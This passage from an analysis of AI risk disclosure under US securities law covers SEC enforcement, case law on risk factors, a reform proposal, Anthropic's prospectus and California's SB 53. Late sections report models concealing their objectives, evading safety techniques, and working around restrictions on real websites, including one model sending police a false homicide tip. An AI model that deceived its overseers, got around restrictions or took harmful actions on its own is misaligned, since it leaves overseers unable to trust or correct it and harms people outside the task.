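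David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, has since suggested that his division is also interested in omitted warnings. On October 30, he told Reuters that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures and that companies must give investors the full picture of potential risks. If they do not, he said, "enforcement will be present". *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reported that investors were worried at the time about a possible AI bubble and about circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. Woodcock therefore seems to have had mainly financial risks in mind.

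Woodcock announced no cases, and the SEC has been bringing fewer. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the year that ended in September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm expects the enforcement division to become more active and to focus on fraud and harm to ordinary investors.

### Warning about what has already happened

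The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), to sue a company for pure silence, even if an SEC rule required it to speak. Investors suing under that rule over a missing AI warning must therefore show that the omission made something the company did say misleading. A separate law covers required facts left out of prospectuses.

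A risk factor can itself be the misleading statement in a shareholder suit. If a company warns that something could happen when it already has, investors can argue that the warning implied it had not. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, made this hypothetical-risk claim a serious threat to companies.

*In re Alphabet* (2021) was a shareholder suit over risk factors, although it concerned a data leak rather than AI. In March 2018, Google found a software bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet. Alphabet, Google's parent, had warned in its 10-K that privacy failures could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially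 changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit to proceed, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024.

*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned in its 10-K for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business, but it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused such data. Facebook argued that its warning was accurate because the misuse had not yet hurt the business when it filed the report. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that presenting improper access as only a possibility could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow.

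The Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's appeal but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. That left the Ninth Circuit's decision in force and the disagreement among appeals courts unresolved.

To see what the disagreement means for AI, suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In March, the chatbot tells several hundred patients to take twice the correct dose. The company finds and fixes the fault, and nobody has sued. In August, it files a report warning that its chatbot "could give inaccurate answers, which could harm our reputation".

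In the Ninth Circuit, investors could argue that the word "could" was misleading given what happened in March, without showing that the company's reputation had already suffered by August. The Third Circuit might well reject the same claim. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a medical device company that had already dropped a distributor warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales. The court read this as a warning about lower sales, and the investors had not shown that sales had already begun to fall. On that reasoning, the chatbot company warned about damage to its reputation, which had not yet occurred. The Sixth Circuit was even less receptive to such claims in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), an unpublished opinion that treated risk warnings as statements about the future from which investors should infer little about the present.

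The Ninth Circuit's approach matters most for AI because Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have their headquarters there. Investors would still have to show that the March failure was material, that the company knew its warning was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Chatbots are widely known to make mistakes, so a warning that one "could give inaccurate answers" would probably not persuade a reasonable investor that it never had. The warning would be more likely to mislead investors if it left out hundreds of dangerous doses. But if the share price did not fall when the news came out, investors would probably have no case, even if patients were badly hurt.

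A company can also easily reduce its legal exposure by writing that its chatbot "has given and may in the future give" inaccurate answers. The warning then no longer implies a clean record, but investors learn nothing about the doses. A court could still find the warning misleading if the failure was serious enough, but the claim would be harder to make.

The SEC has brought hypothetical-risk cases of its own. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over its warnings about user data. In October 2024, Unisys, an information technology company, paid $4 million after it described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew hackers had broken into its systems. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the Unisys case and the others brought with it, arguing that the SEC was faulting companies for leaving out immaterial details. The SEC could use the same theory against a company that warns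 that a serious AI failure might happen when it knows one already has, and the SEC would not have to prove that investors lost money.

### Calling a warning an opinion

Companies sometimes defend a risk factor as an opinion, citing *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about a pharmacy services company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If the chatbot company wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate", investors could not win merely by pointing to a later failure.

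The defense is weaker when the company knew something that undercut its opinion. Under *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead if it omits facts about what the company knew or how it reached its view that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An AI company would be in a similar position if it called its safeguards adequate after its own testers had reported that the safeguards fail.

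The defense applies even less well to the "could" warnings. A company can have an opinion about how likely the chatbot is to fail again, but whether it gave patients the wrong dose in March is a fact. Jones Day's suggestion that the SEC treat risk factors as management's opinions would therefore help companies much more with their predictions than with failures they already knew about.

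## Using securities disclosure to hold frontier AI developers to account

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, warn that such models could cause a catastrophe. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Social Science Research Council propose using securities law to make these companies report on their AI. They consider technical thresholds arbitrary and think public oversight should start instead with AI's effects on a company's operations, customers and earnings, because courts and investors already know how to judge such effects.

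Securities disclosure can hold a developer to account for dangers to the public only if the developer has to file with the SEC, the danger is material to its investors, the developer describes it specifically, and someone acts on the description. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 that is a good test of all four conditions.

### The five-part plan

The plan begins with guidance from SEC staff on how the existing rules apply to AI. The guidance would describe in plain English material AI incidents such as systemic model failures, major outages, the loss of another company's model that a product depends on, and significant changes to safety guardrails. It would also suggest numbers for companies to track, including how often a model produces harmful output and how often users get past its safeguards. If these numbers changed unusually, the company's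 lawyers would consider a filing, but the change would not by itself make an event material.

Next, the SEC would add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K. A model that mispriced thousands of loans could trigger a report if the error had a meaningful effect on the company's customers, compliance or results, but replacing one model with another would not.

To show the need for this item, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most announced business deals or financial results, and an AI model classified about two-thirds of those with enough text as good news. Amazon filed 14, Meta 12 and Microsoft 10. These counts are consistent with companies keeping quiet about AI failures, but they don't show how many material failures there were to report.

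A third part of the plan would add a standing section on AI to the 10-K. Companies would explain where they use AI, how they test and monitor it, who is accountable for it, and which outside suppliers they depend on. This section would draw more information from the largest companies than the 8-K item would, since they file few 8-Ks about AI. The SEC would also keep bringing cases over false AI claims, as it has since 2024. The last part would require more private companies to file with the SEC.

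### What the cybersecurity rule achieved

Strauss and colleagues modeled the two new reporting duties on a 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. If a company discovers a breach on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Friday, March 20, that it is material, the report is due on March 26. If the company concludes that the breach is immaterial, it does not have to file.

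The report must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company. Item 106 of Regulation S-K also requires the company to describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risk and how its board and managers oversee it.

Strauss and colleagues write that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They think companies now disclose incidents faster and in more comparable ways. That is plausible, since the rule created a deadline and a standard place to report, but they offer no before-and-after measurement.

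Many companies initially used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked them to report such incidents under a voluntary item instead. A year later, five banking and securities industry groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that early disclosure can help attackers and confuse investors. Enforcement has also weakened. In November 2025, a month after the proposal came out, the SEC dropped its suit against SolarWinds, a software company it had accused of misleading investors about its security.

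Such a rule would also be harder to apply to AI. A hacked company usually suffers losses itself, from downtime, ransom or lost customers. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harm falls first on the user, and the company may never treat it as an incident.

### The advisory committee and the SEC's reply

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, recommended over some members' dissents that the SEC issue guidance on AI disclosure. Companies would say what they mean by "artificial intelligence", describe any board oversight of it, and report its material effects on their internal operations and on consumers. The committee did not ask for an AI item on Form 8-K or for any change to the rules on private companies. The SEC must respond to the committee's recommendations but does not have to follow them.

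SEC chair Atkins and Commissioner Hester Peirce replied that existing rules suffice. Atkins argued that these rules require companies to disclose AI's material effects on their results, risks and business, and that the SEC should not write special requirements for every new development.

A company may not leave a material AI risk out of its risk factors just because Item 105 doesn't mention AI. But without an 8-K item requiring prompt disclosure of AI failures, it can often wait until its next quarterly report to disclose one. The record so far also gives little reason to expect detailed disclosure under the existing rules. In the two incident studies, companies reported only about 2 percent of known AI incidents in their filings, although nobody knows how many of the rest were material.

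### Who has to file

When Strauss and colleagues published their plan in October 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to file 10-Ks or 8-Ks. A private company must start filing them once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors include institutions and wealthy people. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit from 500 shareholders of any kind. It also excluded employees who receive shares as pay. Investors can further reduce the count by pooling their money in a special purpose vehicle, which counts as one shareholder.

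Suppose a private company's shareholders are 40 venture funds, 10 investment vehicles with 300 investors each, and 2,000 employees. That gives 5,040 people and funds a stake in the company, but the law counts only 50 holders because it treats each vehicle as one holder and excludes the employees.

Strauss and colleagues would count the investors inside each vehicle and narrow the exclusion for employees. They also suggest requiring a company to register once it has raised $1 billion in private offerings or has 250 shareholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, which is 141 times the proposed $1 billion limit. Congress would have to change the 2,000-shareholder limit because it is in the statute. The SEC could change how vehicles are counted, which is set by a rule older than the JOBS Act.

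Anthropic decided to go public without any such change. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on June 1 and filed the public version on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). On November 10, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $58 billion to $64 billion for the company and selling shareholders. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, reported that the listing was set for November 19.

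Among other developers, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have filed with the SEC for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), has published a prospectus. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that OpenAI had filed to go public, but Barmann expected the company to delay its offering, probably until 2027.

The gap in disclosure by private companies is smaller than it was in 2025, mainly because developers wanted to sell shares to the public. A developer that can raise enough money privately may still release powerful models without filing annual reports. The warnings in a prospectus also may not continue in later filings. The five-year on-ramp that the SEC proposed in May 2026 would let Anthropic leave them out of its annual reports.

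### Whether the danger is material to investors

A catastrophe would clearly matter to the shareholders of a company whose whole business is AI. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and there is a 1 percent chance that one of its models will cause a disaster with $10 trillion in damage. The disaster would wipe out the company:

- Expected loss to shareholders: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion
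- Expected loss to everyone else: 0.01 × $9 trillion = $90 billion

The $10 billion expected loss is easily material, so the company would have to warn investors. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If the disaster did $20 trillion in damage instead, their expected loss would still be $10 billion, while everyone else's would rise to $190 billion. Investors therefore have reason to care whether a disaster destroys the company, but little financial reason to care how much more damage it does.

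Insurance would not close this gap. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Smaller harms are a different problem, because they may cost a large developer almost nothing. Strauss and colleagues reply that lawsuits turn harm to outsiders into a cost for companies. They cite a case over a teenager's suicide that a court allowed to proceed against Character.AI and Google in May 2025. Their argument holds when victims can identify the company and sue, which is rarely possible with disinformation or mass surveillance.

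Small incidents can also be material as evidence of a larger risk. If a model evades a restriction but does trivial damage, investors might still learn from the event that the company's controls don't work. The Supreme Court's decision in *Matrixx*, on early reports of a drug's side effects, gives this argument some support, but it is unclear how far courts would extend that decision to AI.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who bought shares partly for that purpose might consider safety failures important even when they cost little. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce this balancing duty, because Delaware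 law reserves such suits for shareholders with large enough stakes.

### How specific Anthropic's warnings are

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. But length is weak evidence of candor. The quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

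Some of the warnings are specific. Anthropic states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft did not mention such dangers in the 2024 reports that the Maastricht team coded. Anthropic also warns that because its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developers intend) could undermine that research or the training of later models. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

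Anthropic also acknowledges that some problems have already occurred, rather than presenting them all as hypothetical. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That wording gives no dates, numbers or consequences.

The warning about AI acting on its own is more hypothetical, describing a risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Seventeen days before filing, Anthropic had published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip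 about a homicide. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The passages that Ortutay, Nolan and ABC News quote from the prospectus describe the general risk without naming these incidents. ABC News mentions the false tip only in its photo captions. Press accounts quote only a small part of a 93-page section, so the incidents may appear elsewhere in it.

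Even if it did, investors would struggle to sue over the omission. Anthropic had already published the incidents, so the information was available to the market. The company could also argue that minor actions on a few websites are not harmful actions "at scale". A company that had kept similar incidents secret would have a much weaker defense.

Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's filing is. Nolan calls it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks it plays down the danger, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and mentions existential risk only briefly. On that risk, Anthropic reports that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, but it doesn't say how likely it considers a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability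 that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence about whether liability makes companies' disclosures vague. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a false or incomplete registration statement without proving that the company knew about the problem. That liability gives the company a reason to include specific facts as well as boilerplate, and Anthropic included plenty of both. But Anthropic talked about AI risk more than most companies before it filed, so a less outspoken developer with the same liability might include only boilerplate.

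### Who would act on a warning

Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, Anthropic's new shareholders would have little power to vote out directors who ignore a serious risk. Its founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so they may respond to safety concerns that shareholders would overlook. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

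New shareholders can still sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Strauss and colleagues rely on this kind of market pressure to reward good AI governance. The pressure works only if investors can tell good governance from bad, and only for risks that threaten their returns. An investor might also read a warning about extremely capable models as a sign of future profits.

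The SEC can question a filing or punish a false one, but it does not decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy. Critics of using securities law to hold AI developers to account object that the agency lacks the technical expertise to evaluate frontier models. The SEC has a chief AI officer and an AI task force, but Strauss and colleagues note that these focus more on the agency's own use of AI.

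Many cases would not require much technical expertise. In the *Presto* case, SEC lawyers compared what executives told investors with what those executives knew, and did not have to judge the quality of a speech recognition model. They could likewise compare a developer's claims about its safeguards with its testers' reports. Expertise would matter more if the testers disagreed with one another or the company had never run the right tests.

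### California's safety law

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, already requires something similar. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they sell shares to the public.

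Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, where Anthropic's prospectus locates some of its most specific warnings. The duty to report incidents differs from the proposed 8-K item in almost every respect:

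| | Proposed AI item on Form 8-K | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that file with the SEC | Frontier developers, public or private |
| Trigger | A material effect on the business | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death |
| Deadline | Four business days after finding the incident material, if it follows the cybersecurity rule | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
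| Who receives the report | The public | California's Office of Emergency Services, with public access restricted |
| Who can enforce it | The SEC, and shareholders in some cases | The state attorney general |

Under SB 53, a developer cannot avoid reporting an incident by concluding that it won't affect the share price. The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own published framework, whereas liability under securities law would mostly depend on whether the company misled investors about it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company with, by Mowshowitz's count, $131 billion on hand. Alphabet paid hundreds of times as much to settle the Google+ suit.

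SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The false police tip and most of the other actions that Anthropic reported on October 9 would probably not qualify, and they would probably also be too minor for the proposed 8-K item.
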